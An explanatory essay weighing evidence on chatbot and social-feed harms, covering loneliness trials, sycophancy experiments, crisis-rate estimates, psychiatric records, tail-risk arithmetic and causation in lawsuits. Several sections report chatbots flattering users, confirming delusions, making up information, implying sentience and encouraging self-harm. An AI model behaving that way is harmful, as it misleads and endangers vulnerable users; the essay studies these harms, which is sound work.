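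β is the estimated difference between the groups in a statistical model. With a p-value of 0.03, plausible values run from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). If AI assistants made people lonely only while they used them, the benefit of a break should shrink once they resumed. Perhaps people kept up some of the contacts they had made, though chance could also have pushed either estimate up or down.

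Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a friend, and 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. A woman who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet may end up having lunch with him, which wouldn't happen if a chatbot fixed it for her. A tool that does its job well could therefore cause loneliness without flattery or any attempt to prolong the chat, as could any technology that saves people from asking one another for help.

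These findings also help interpret the unchanged social time in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. If using any chatbot replaces some human contact, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

Other researchers have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. On the second day, the average loneliness score was 32.9 after the chat and 37.1 in the control group, a difference (d = 0.14) that narrowly missed statistical significance.

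Loneliness fell over the week in the control group as well, probably because people were answering the same questions every day. An improvement over time is therefore not enough to show that a programme works. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, but she describes no comparison group, so some of that decline might have happened without the chatbot.

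The results of the French trial and the week-long one may both be right, since the trials measured loneliness at different times. Talking to a chatbot can comfort someone for an hour and still leave them with less time with friends over a month. The week-long result may also be biased, because the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and those who found the chatbot unhelpful may have been more likely to drop out.

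University of British Columbia researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

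### Compared with what?

A chatbot can therefore seem to relieve loneliness, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on what the comparison group does. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that this is true of chatbot research in general. The effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The same replies could harm a lonely man who would otherwise have talked to his wife and help one who would otherwise have sat alone going over a quarrel with his brother.

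Tappin applies this to the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues. In one of its experiments, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the measured difference might come from that chatbot condemning people, not only from the other one flattering them. The finding that chatbots affirm people's actions about 50% more often than humans do has a similar weakness, because most of the humans were strangers on Reddit or newspaper advice columnists. A user's spouse or best friend might take the user's side more readily than they would, and perhaps more readily than the chatbot.

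Ibrahim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a neutral chatbot for comparison, and some effects of sycophancy do seem harder to find that way. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they tested whether one conversation about a conflict made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The sycophantic chatbot did neither, compared with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that some of the effect in the earlier study may have depended on how critical its comparison chatbot was.

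But most people wouldn't otherwise turn to a neutral chatbot either, and the trial doesn't show what their social satisfaction would have been with no chatbot at all. It measured satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, and the people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. The published averages were 5.70 for the neutral chatbot and 5.51 for the other. If the average without a chatbot would have been 5.4, both chatbots improved satisfaction, and the neutral one did so more. If it would have been 5.9, both reduced it.

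The same objection applies to evidence that chatbots help. Tappin discusses Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for mental health treatment. In a four-week trial, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with Therabot than people on a waiting list for it. Some research suggests that being on a waiting list makes symptoms worse, which would exaggerate the benefit. A human therapist would have been a harder comparison, but the waiting list may be the realistic one for someone who faces months of waiting for a therapist.

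One experiment that Tappin describes, from the same series as the week-long trial of AI companions, comes unusually close to comparing the two technologies directly. Researchers asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the people who talked to GPT-3 and those who talked to a stranger, but didn't fall in the other two groups.

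The chatbot did better on momentary loneliness than YouTube, which recommends videos. But people watched YouTube for only 15 minutes, which can show little about the effects of a month of recommendations, and the result doesn't cover lost sleep or false beliefs. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots are safer than feeds, though it counts against assuming that a more responsive product must have worse effects on its average user.

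For Tappin, the right comparison depends on what somebody wants to know. A developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot needs to compare two versions of it. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all needs to know what her son would do instead, which may be homework, a phone call or three hours of TikTok. Answering the second question requires data on which activities chatbots replace, and Tappin says these data are still scarce and difficult to collect. The alternatives may also change as chatbots spread, because a friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot too.

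### Leaving a feed and changing its ranking

Trials of feeds come in the same two kinds. Some researchers ask people to leave a platform, a design similar to Zhao's experiment with AI assistants. Others change the order of the posts but keep everyone on the platform, just as everyone still uses a chatbot in the comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

In deactivation studies, people report better well-being after leaving social media, according to El Malki and colleagues. Tappin's question applies here too, because these studies compare a platform with whatever replaced it. Some people who leave may spend the extra time with friends, while others may watch television or open a different app, and the average benefit depends on how many do each.

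Leaving a platform also removes much more than the ranking. A woman who deactivates Facebook loses the feed ranked by predicted engagement, but also her cousin's wedding photos, arguments with strangers, advertisements and the local group that posts road closures. If she feels better, losing any of these could be the reason. The AI trial has the same limitation, because people who give up ChatGPT lose both its agreeable manner and its help with spreadsheets.

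Researchers have to change a feed's ranking to learn what effect it has. El Malki and colleagues cite an experiment that moved antidemocratic posts lower in people's feeds. This reduced partisan animosity (hostility towards supporters of the other party) and didn't make the feed worse to use. The result shows that ranking can affect how people feel about one another even when every post remains available. But the experiment dealt only with hostile material, and a platform could show less of that while still ranking everything else by predicted engagement.

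Platforms' own experiments often measure use rather than well-being. Meta's 2020 tests of partly chronological feeds, for example, found large falls in time spent. Some of that lost time might have gone to posts that people regretted reading and some to messages from family, so time spent is a poor substitute for asking people how they are.

Trials that assign a different feed to a few thousand people have another limitation. Those people's friends and favourite creators keep the old ranking, so they go on writing what it rewards. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, creators might change what they post, so a trial with individual users can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a platform-wide change. The problem is smaller for chatbots because most conversations with them are private, but it doesn't disappear. If a million people went back to asking friends for help instead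 of ChatGPT, the change would affect those friends too.

### Why the effects cannot be subtracted

The table shows the main results. The sample sizes are for whole trials, so each comparison within a trial may involve fewer people.

| Trial | Sample and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction 0.19 points lower out of 7 (d = 0.20), no clear change in time with others |
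| Cheng and colleagues | 800 people, one conversation | Sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot | Feeling in the right up 1.03 points, willingness to repair down 0.49 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Different voices and kinds of conversation | No significant effects |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 people, 28 days | Daily personal AI conversation or usual habits | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
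| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, two weeks | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Less loneliness after the longer break (β = −0.10) |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Daily chatbot session or none | Less loneliness on four of seven days |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Less loneliness only with the fellow student |
| Meta's tests, cited by El Malki and colleagues | 2020 | Partly chronological or usual feed | Time spent down 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram |

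A 20% fall in time spent and a 0.19-point fall in satisfaction are different kinds of outcome, and no formula converts one into the other, so comparing them can't show which product is more harmful.

Two trials that both ask about loneliness can still differ in what they subtract. Let S stand for the average loneliness of people who use a sycophantic chatbot, C for those who use a neutral one, F for those who use a feed and N for those who use neither product. A trial of sycophancy measures S − C. A trial of leaving a feed measures F − N. Taking one result from the other gives

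(S − C) − (F − N)

which doesn't answer the question of whether the chatbot or the feed makes people lonelier. The answer to that is S − F, and researchers can get it by assigning people to one product or the other. They could also combine S − N with F − N, but only if N were the same in both trials. It probably wouldn't be. Some people who give up ChatGPT will spend more time on Instagram, and some who give up Instagram will spend more time on ChatGPT, so each product may be part of the other's comparison group.

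Converting the gaps to standard deviations doesn't solve this problem and adds another. The gap of 4.2 points on the second day of the companion trial has a d of 0.14, while the gap of 0.19 points in Ibrahim's trial has a d of 0.20, because the scales and the spread of people's answers differ. The size of d also depends on how it is calculated. For repeatedly measured outcomes, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the gap by the spread of participants' averages over the trial. Averaging evens out good and bad weeks, which usually makes the spread smaller and d larger than in a single survey.

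Each study also recruited a particular group, and even a perfectly measured average for one group wouldn't be the average for all users. First-semester students have just left home and are surrounded by other people looking for friends, so a text from a stranger may help them more than it would help a widower of 70. Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used ChatGPT and were willing to stop, while Fréget and colleagues asked people to start talking about personal matters every day.

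A useful trial would assign people to a feed, a chatbot or neither for several months, record how they spent their time, and ask everyone the same questions about sleep, loneliness and relationships. It would need at least two versions of each product to separate the effect of using it from the effect of the feed's ranking or the chatbot's agreeableness.

The evidence so far suggests only that chatbots may produce small average changes across very many users, a pattern people more often associate with feeds. This evidence comes mainly from the modest difference in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found and from the two trials in which people took up or gave up AI. None of these studies lasted longer than a month, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the effect would grow over a year or level off. Li and colleagues argue that even modest effects can matter if they persist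 or reach a large population. A fall of 0.19 points would be trivial for one person on one evening, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could make companionship slightly worse for a great many people without giving any one of them a reason to complain.

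## Whether harm falls on a few people or spreads across many

Short trials can detect a small change in the average user, but they could easily miss a rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot caused a psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Even if all of them had used that chatbot, the expected number of crises would have been 0.14. In the French trial, where about 6,200 people talked to an AI every day, the expected number would have been 0.6.

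Because of these gaps, chatbots may seem to hurt a few people badly while feeds change many people slightly. To check whether this is true, researchers have to look for rare, severe harm from both products. For chatbots, they have used companies' own counts, saved conversations and psychiatric records.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show possible signs of a crisis in a given week. The last column below converts its percentages into numbers of people.

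| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

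Rare signs are hard to count because even accurate software raises false alarms. Suppose five users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis. The software finds four of them and wrongly flags three of the other 9,995. Its total of seven in 10,000 happens to match OpenAI's figure, but three of the seven are mistakes. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* when they used a language model to search for messages expressing violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read all 133 flagged messages and confirmed only 82.

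A weekly figure also leaves the yearly share uncertain. The yearly share must lie somewhere between 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different people did so each week.

Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, just as they call a helpline, and nobody would judge a helpline by how many of its callers are suicidal. Suppose 10,000 suicidal people use a chatbot in one week, and it makes 100 of them worse and helps 300. OpenAI's method would count 10,000 people, the same number as if the chatbot had made 300 worse and helped 100.

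Some overlap between chatbot use and mental illness would occur by coincidence. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages. Many young people will therefore have used a chatbot shortly before their first episode, whether or not the chatbot affected them.

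OpenAI could give a better idea of the harm by publishing how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in conversations about psychosis or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

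### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined the chatbot's part in the conversation as well as the user's condition. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and they used its software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values.

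The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), they found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Many of these users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

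These are shares of conversations, so a man who discusses his persecution every night for a month contributes thirty of them. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who come to regret a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the ratings could also be too high. Another version of Claude assigned them, and although the researchers report that over 95% of its ratings agreed with human ones, they counted ratings one level apart as agreement. A "moderate" conversation that the model rated "severe" would count, and even a few such errors could greatly inflate a category this rare. The transcripts also can't show what the user would have believed without Claude.

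About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The moderate cases include chatbots endorsing a questionable belief or ruling on who was right in a quarrel. These results don't suggest a sharp division between a few disastrous conversations and millions of harmless ones. If some of the moderate cases do slight damage, chatbots may harm many people a little as well as a few people badly.

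### What chat logs and medical records add

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed show how bad the worst cases can be. The logs came from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, as in the related study by Mehta and colleagues. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and about 21% implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56% of these messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

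When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, but in 17% according to another passage.

None of this shows how common such conversations are. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and many came from a support group. The researchers also left out logs that contained no evidence of delusions. There was no comparison group of ordinary users, so it isn't clear whether the sycophancy in these logs was unusual.

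With medical records, researchers know how many patients they started with. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched the notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found chatbots mentioned in 126 patients' notes. They judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions, which affected 11.

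Gazeta.ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes some of the others. Six patients had stronger suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to harm themselves. Five had an eating disorder that grew worse as they used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. However, 32 patients had used chatbots for support or to learn about their condition, and 20 had used them to organise everyday tasks.

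Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of 54,000 and 30% of 126, but neither percentage measures the risk to a patient who uses a chatbot. The 54,000 include patients who never used one, while the 126 are only those whose chatbot use a doctor recorded, and doctors are more likely to record it if something went wrong. Aarhus University's *New research* calls the recorded cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and reports that notes of harmful use clearly increased over time. The increase could mean more harm, more people using chatbots, or more doctors asking about them.

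A larger American study found fewer cases, though it looked only for psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They classified 28, or about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely seemed to have set off new ones.

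The Vanderbilt researchers also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of having used it. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is watching him may never have talked to it. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint of the study, another 17 patients with psychosis had used AI with no clear benefit or harm.

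Twenty-four of the 28 chatbot-linked cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this to the model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so some increase would be likely even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models.

### Who is more susceptible

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but had not used it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age may explain part of the difference, since first episodes usually occur in young people, who may also be more likely to use chatbots.

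Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, examined 20 media reports for a review in *Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, he concluded that chatbots may amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it remains unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, says the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

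A psychiatric history is probably not the only thing that makes someone susceptible. In the Claude conversations, risky exchanges were more likely to have led to a distorted belief or a regretted action when the user showed signs of vulnerability. But the strongest associations were with emotional attachment to Claude and with treating it as an authority, and both can occur in people who have never been ill. The simulated user in the model by Chandra and colleagues wasn't ill either. If susceptibility depends on how people use a chatbot and what is happening in their lives, someone who is safe one year could be at risk the next, for example after a divorce.

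People also differ in how they respond to feeds. Li and colleagues discuss the Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model, which attributes such differences to personal characteristics, stage of development and social circumstances. The model fits a study they cite, in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some adolescents and worse for others.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose a feed makes 100 of a school's 1,000 pupils feel much worse, makes another 100 feel better by the same amount and doesn't affect the rest. The average change is zero. Researchers can look for the pupils who feel worse, but Li and colleagues caution that searching through subgroups can give unreliable results. If researchers tested 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold and the feed had no effect on anyone, they should expect one false alarm on average. The adolescent study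 measured associations too, so it can't show that social media caused the differences.

Feeds can also contribute to severe harm to individuals, not just small changes across many people. In 2022 a London coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that 14-year-old Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. Algorithms had selected some of that content without her asking for it. One inquest can't show how often this happens.

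The contrast between the two products may partly reflect how researchers have studied them. Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from lawsuits, support groups and psychiatric wards, where severe cases are likely to appear. Research on feeds has relied more on surveys and large experiments, which mainly show averages.

### How a small shift can fill the tail

A slight change across a whole population can itself produce many severe cases. Suppose that a trait such as anxiety follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that people are in danger if they score more than two standard deviations above the average. The share of people beyond that line is:

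1 − Φ(2) = 2.28%

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Now suppose that a feed makes everyone slightly more anxious, by 0.05 standard deviations. The line is then only 1.95 standard deviations above the new average:

1 − Φ(1.95) = 2.56%

The difference is about 0.284 percentage points, or 284,000 people in a population of 100 million. Hardly anyone would notice a change of this size in themselves. A chatbot that caused a crisis in one person in 10,000 and had no effect on anyone else would harm 10,000 people in the same population.

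The comparison depends heavily on where the danger line lies:

| Danger line (standard deviations above average) | People beyond it before the shift, per 100 million | Extra people after a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275,000 | 284,000 |
| 3 | 135,000 | 23,900 |
| 4 | 3,170 | 740 |

A small shift pushes fewer people into more extreme conditions. With a cutoff about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, the shift and the separate hazard would each account for 10,000 cases. A small shift from feeds could therefore produce most of the moderately severe cases while a rare hazard from chatbots produced most of the extreme ones.

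The same calculation applies to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 0.20 standard deviations in social satisfaction between users of sycophantic and neutral chatbots. If that gap lasted and applied equally to everyone, it would push about 1.3 million more people in 100 million to more than two standard deviations below the average. These people would be very dissatisfied with their social lives, which is much less severe than psychosis, but chatbots would then be causing both severe harm to a few people and milder harm across many.

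### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If 5% of people move by a full standard deviation and the rest don't move at all, the average shift is still 0.05. But if the 5% are a random mix, about 680,000 more people in 100 million cross the line, more than twice as many as before. The number depends on who is susceptible. The same average shift would add no cases if those 5 million people all started below the average, and 5 million cases if they all started between one and two standard deviations above it.

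The tail can also grow when the average doesn't change. Suppose a feed makes some teenagers more anxious and others less so, with individual effects that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.32. If these effects are normally distributed and unrelated to the teenagers' initial anxiety, the spread of anxiety widens by 5%. The share above the danger threshold then rises from 2.28% to 2.84%, or roughly 566,000 more people in 100 million, but a trial that compared only the averages would miss this increase.

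Real traits may not follow a bell curve either, and a poor fit matters most far from the average. Psychosis may also not be the far end of a trait that everyone has to some degree. If it is a separate condition with its own causes, a slight increase in everyone's suspicion might produce no new cases.

The number of people who cross a line is also a poor measure of how much each of them suffers. In the original example, someone who goes from 1.97 to 2.02 standard deviations has hardly changed, while someone who has a psychotic episode may lose a job or a marriage. The 284,000 cases and the 10,000 cases are therefore not equally harmful, person for person. Crossing the line matters more if something changes at that point, for instance if people stop going to work.

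### Who has the missing data

To find out how the harm is distributed, researchers would have to record how each person was doing beforehand, what they used and how much, and how they were doing months later, then publish the whole range of changes. A comparison group would show how many people would have got worse anyway.

An experiment would need very large groups to detect a rare harm from a chatbot. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a psychiatric crisis during the study for other reasons, and that using the chatbot causes one more crisis per 10,000 people. With 100,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 100 crises without the chatbot and 110 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each group, they would expect 1,000 and 1,100, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Few organisations other than the chatbot companies could run an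 experiment of that size.

The companies that run chatbots and feeds hold the conversations and the records of what each person saw, but they usually can't tell what happened to the user afterward. If a distressed user stops writing to ChatGPT, he may have recovered, gone into hospital or switched to another chatbot. Hospitals and health insurers have the diagnoses but seldom the chats. Patients may also withhold details. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some disclosed using a chatbot but not what they had told it.

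Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. These cases could help show whether severe harm is the far end of a common pattern or something separate. If many users came close to a delusion for each user who developed one, that would suggest a common pattern.

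In a first attempt to combine the two kinds of record, researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness to their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether their conversations changed before their symptoms did. Only patients will take part, so the study won't measure how many other people had similar conversations and stayed well.

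## Whether harm can be traced to the product

If researchers had every message a man exchanged with a chatbot and his complete medical history, they might see that he fell ill after talking to it for weeks. They would still have to work out whether he would have fallen ill anyway. In cases about drugs and chemicals, American courts distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of injury, from specific causation, which means that it did so in a particular person. Trials and medical records can help with general causation, but a family that sues needs to prove both.

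Chatbot harm looks easier to trace than feed harm because a chat leaves a written record of the exchange.

### What a transcript can establish

A transcript records what the user and the chatbot wrote, in order and usually with times, which is enough to resolve some of the factual disputes in the lawsuits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The complete transcript would show who raised each idea first and whether the replies changed after he gave his age.

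Transcripts often also contain the user's reasons. Suppose the office worker types that he is going to complain to his manager because Dana's favour was a trick. If the chatbot had suggested an hour earlier that it was a trick, while he still doubted it, the transcript shows that he adopted the chatbot's explanation. People who watch videos don't usually write down what they thought of them.

What people write can still be insincere or ambiguous. In a case unrelated to chatbot harm, California prosecutors used a question to ChatGPT as evidence against Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom they accused of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire. According to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*, he asked while reporting the blaze whether someone is responsible for a fire caused by cigarettes. Prosecutors argued that he was building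 an alibi, but a frightened smoker could have asked the same question. The jury that convicted him in November 2026 also had location data placing him 30 feet from the flames.

A product's memory may provide further evidence. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025), whose son's death led to the first of the well-known lawsuits, described chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". If a company keeps such notes, they could help show what its software had recorded about a child's state of mind, which matters to a claim that the company failed to act. But the notes would be a language model's summaries, not diagnoses.

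Chat records also let an expert test how often a chatbot would repeat a harmful reply. Because a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, an expert with the same version of the model and the same instructions could submit the office worker's conversation a thousand times, through the message expressing his doubt about Dana. If the chatbot explained away her favour in 900 replies, the product would have a consistent tendency to do so, whereas if it did so in only two, the original reply was rare. The expert could then submit the same conversation to a less agreeable model and compare the results.

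However, nobody can test what the man would have believed without the chatbot. He might have decided that the favour was a trick while lying awake, or heard the idea from his sister. The transcript contains only what he told the chatbot, so it may omit a change in his medication or the two hours he spent on TikTok between messages. Ruling out other explanations can narrow the possibilities. IT-Online reports that the police found no family or emotional cause for Mathias's death. That would help his parents' case if the investigation was thorough, but failing to find another cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

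### What a feed leaves behind

A feed's software also generates detailed records, which could include every post the platform displayed, how long each stayed on a user's screen and the score that put it there. Users seldom have anything like a full copy of these records, but a chatbot's user can usually scroll back through the conversation.

The inquest into Molly Russell's death shows what investigators can do with such records once they have them. Molly died in November 2017, and the inquest heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts. About 2,100 of them, or more than 11 a day, concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

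This was attribution in the sense used here, and it didn't require a conversation. The record had limits that a transcript might not have had. It showed that Molly saved a post, but not whether the post deepened her despair or expressed what she already felt. The total also left out posts she looked at without saving, liking or sharing. The coroner named depression alongside online content in his conclusion and did not have to estimate her chances of survival without Instagram. An English inquest also has no power to decide whether a company is legally liable.

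### From a risk in the population to one person's case

Where nobody can say what would have happened to one person, researchers can start with a group. Imagine that 100 of every 10,000 teenagers who don't use a certain feed become depressed in a year, compared with 120 of every 10,000 who do, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The relative risk, or RR, is 120 divided by 100, which is 1.2. Without the feed, one would expect 20 fewer cases among its users. Those 20 as a share of the 120 are the excess fraction:

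excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 = 17%

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 users | Cases beyond the expected 100 | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the excess fraction were the probability that the feed caused her depression, she would need a relative risk above 2. Some courts have used that threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals.

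On this reasoning, a harm can be large in total and still fail the test in every case. If ten million teenagers use the feed and the relative risk is 1.2, the feed makes 20,000 of them depressed each year, in addition to 100,000 who would have become depressed without it. There would be no way to tell from these figures which users belong to which group. If all 120,000 sued, the company could argue in each case that the user would probably have become depressed anyway. It would be right five times out of six, and it would pay nothing for the 20,000 cases it had caused.

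Rare harm from a chatbot can fail the test in the same way. If 1,000 in a million people have a psychiatric crisis for other reasons and a chatbot causes 100 more, the excess fraction is only 9%. Transcripts could help by sorting the cases. If the chatbot had endorsed a delusion in 150 of the 1,100 cases, including all 100 that it caused, the excess fraction within that group would be 67%, enough to pass the test. A record of what each person saw on a feed could also sort cases, such as by separating teenagers whose feeds were full of posts about self-harm from those who mostly saw football.

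The excess fraction is a disputed guide to individual cases because it counts only the net change in the number of cases. The feed in the example might have caused 60 cases of depression per 10,000 users and prevented 40 by giving isolated teenagers some company. There would still be 120 cases and a relative risk of 1.2, but the feed would have caused half of those cases, not the 17% given by the excess fraction. The excess fraction can also miss changes in timing. If a feed makes 100 teenagers depressed in March who would otherwise have become depressed in December, the number of cases that year is unchanged and the excess fraction is zero, even though each teenager became depressed nine months early.

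Because the fraction is an average, a girl who used the feed for ten minutes a day and had several other reasons to be depressed probably has a weaker claim than it suggests, while one who used it all day may have a stronger one. The relative risk may also be wrong if teenagers who were already unhappy spent more time on the feed. The fraction is a useful starting point if the study behind it is sound, but a court still needs evidence about the individual plaintiff.

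### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first trial over alleged addiction to social media depended largely on evidence of that kind. Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that she alleged she had used YouTube and Instagram addictively from a young age, and that this contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which took place in Los Angeles in early 2026 and served as a test case for thousands of others.

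Her lawyers' main claims were that the companies had designed or run their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the danger. They blamed features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, in which a feed has no last page. The jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. According to KSAT's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), this was because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post on them.

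Both sides argued about what would have happened to Kaley without the platforms. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She described an emotional rush from likes and notifications, and said she had not had the feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and its beauty filters. Victoria Burke, a therapist who worked with her in 2019, testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". The companies pointed to her family history, difficulties at home and school, and learning disabilities, and argued that she had used the platforms to cope with problems she already had.

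A therapist can treat an anxious girl without deciding what made her anxious, so Meta's point that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause is weaker evidence than it sounds. Persuasion's *“Social Media Addiction” Is Way More Complicated Than You Think*, by a clinician and a lawyer, draws this distinction between treating a patient and establishing cause in court. It also partly supports the defence, because many teenagers have problems like Kaley's without using social media, and the American Psychiatric Association does not recognise social media addiction as a disorder.

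YouTube used its own records to argue that it had played little part. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that, according to the company's data, Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts for an average of one minute a day since the format began. Shorts is the part of YouTube with infinite scroll, but it launched in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure doesn't cover the years when she said the habit formed. It also leaves out autoplay on ordinary videos, and a low average over several years doesn't rule out a few months of heavy use.

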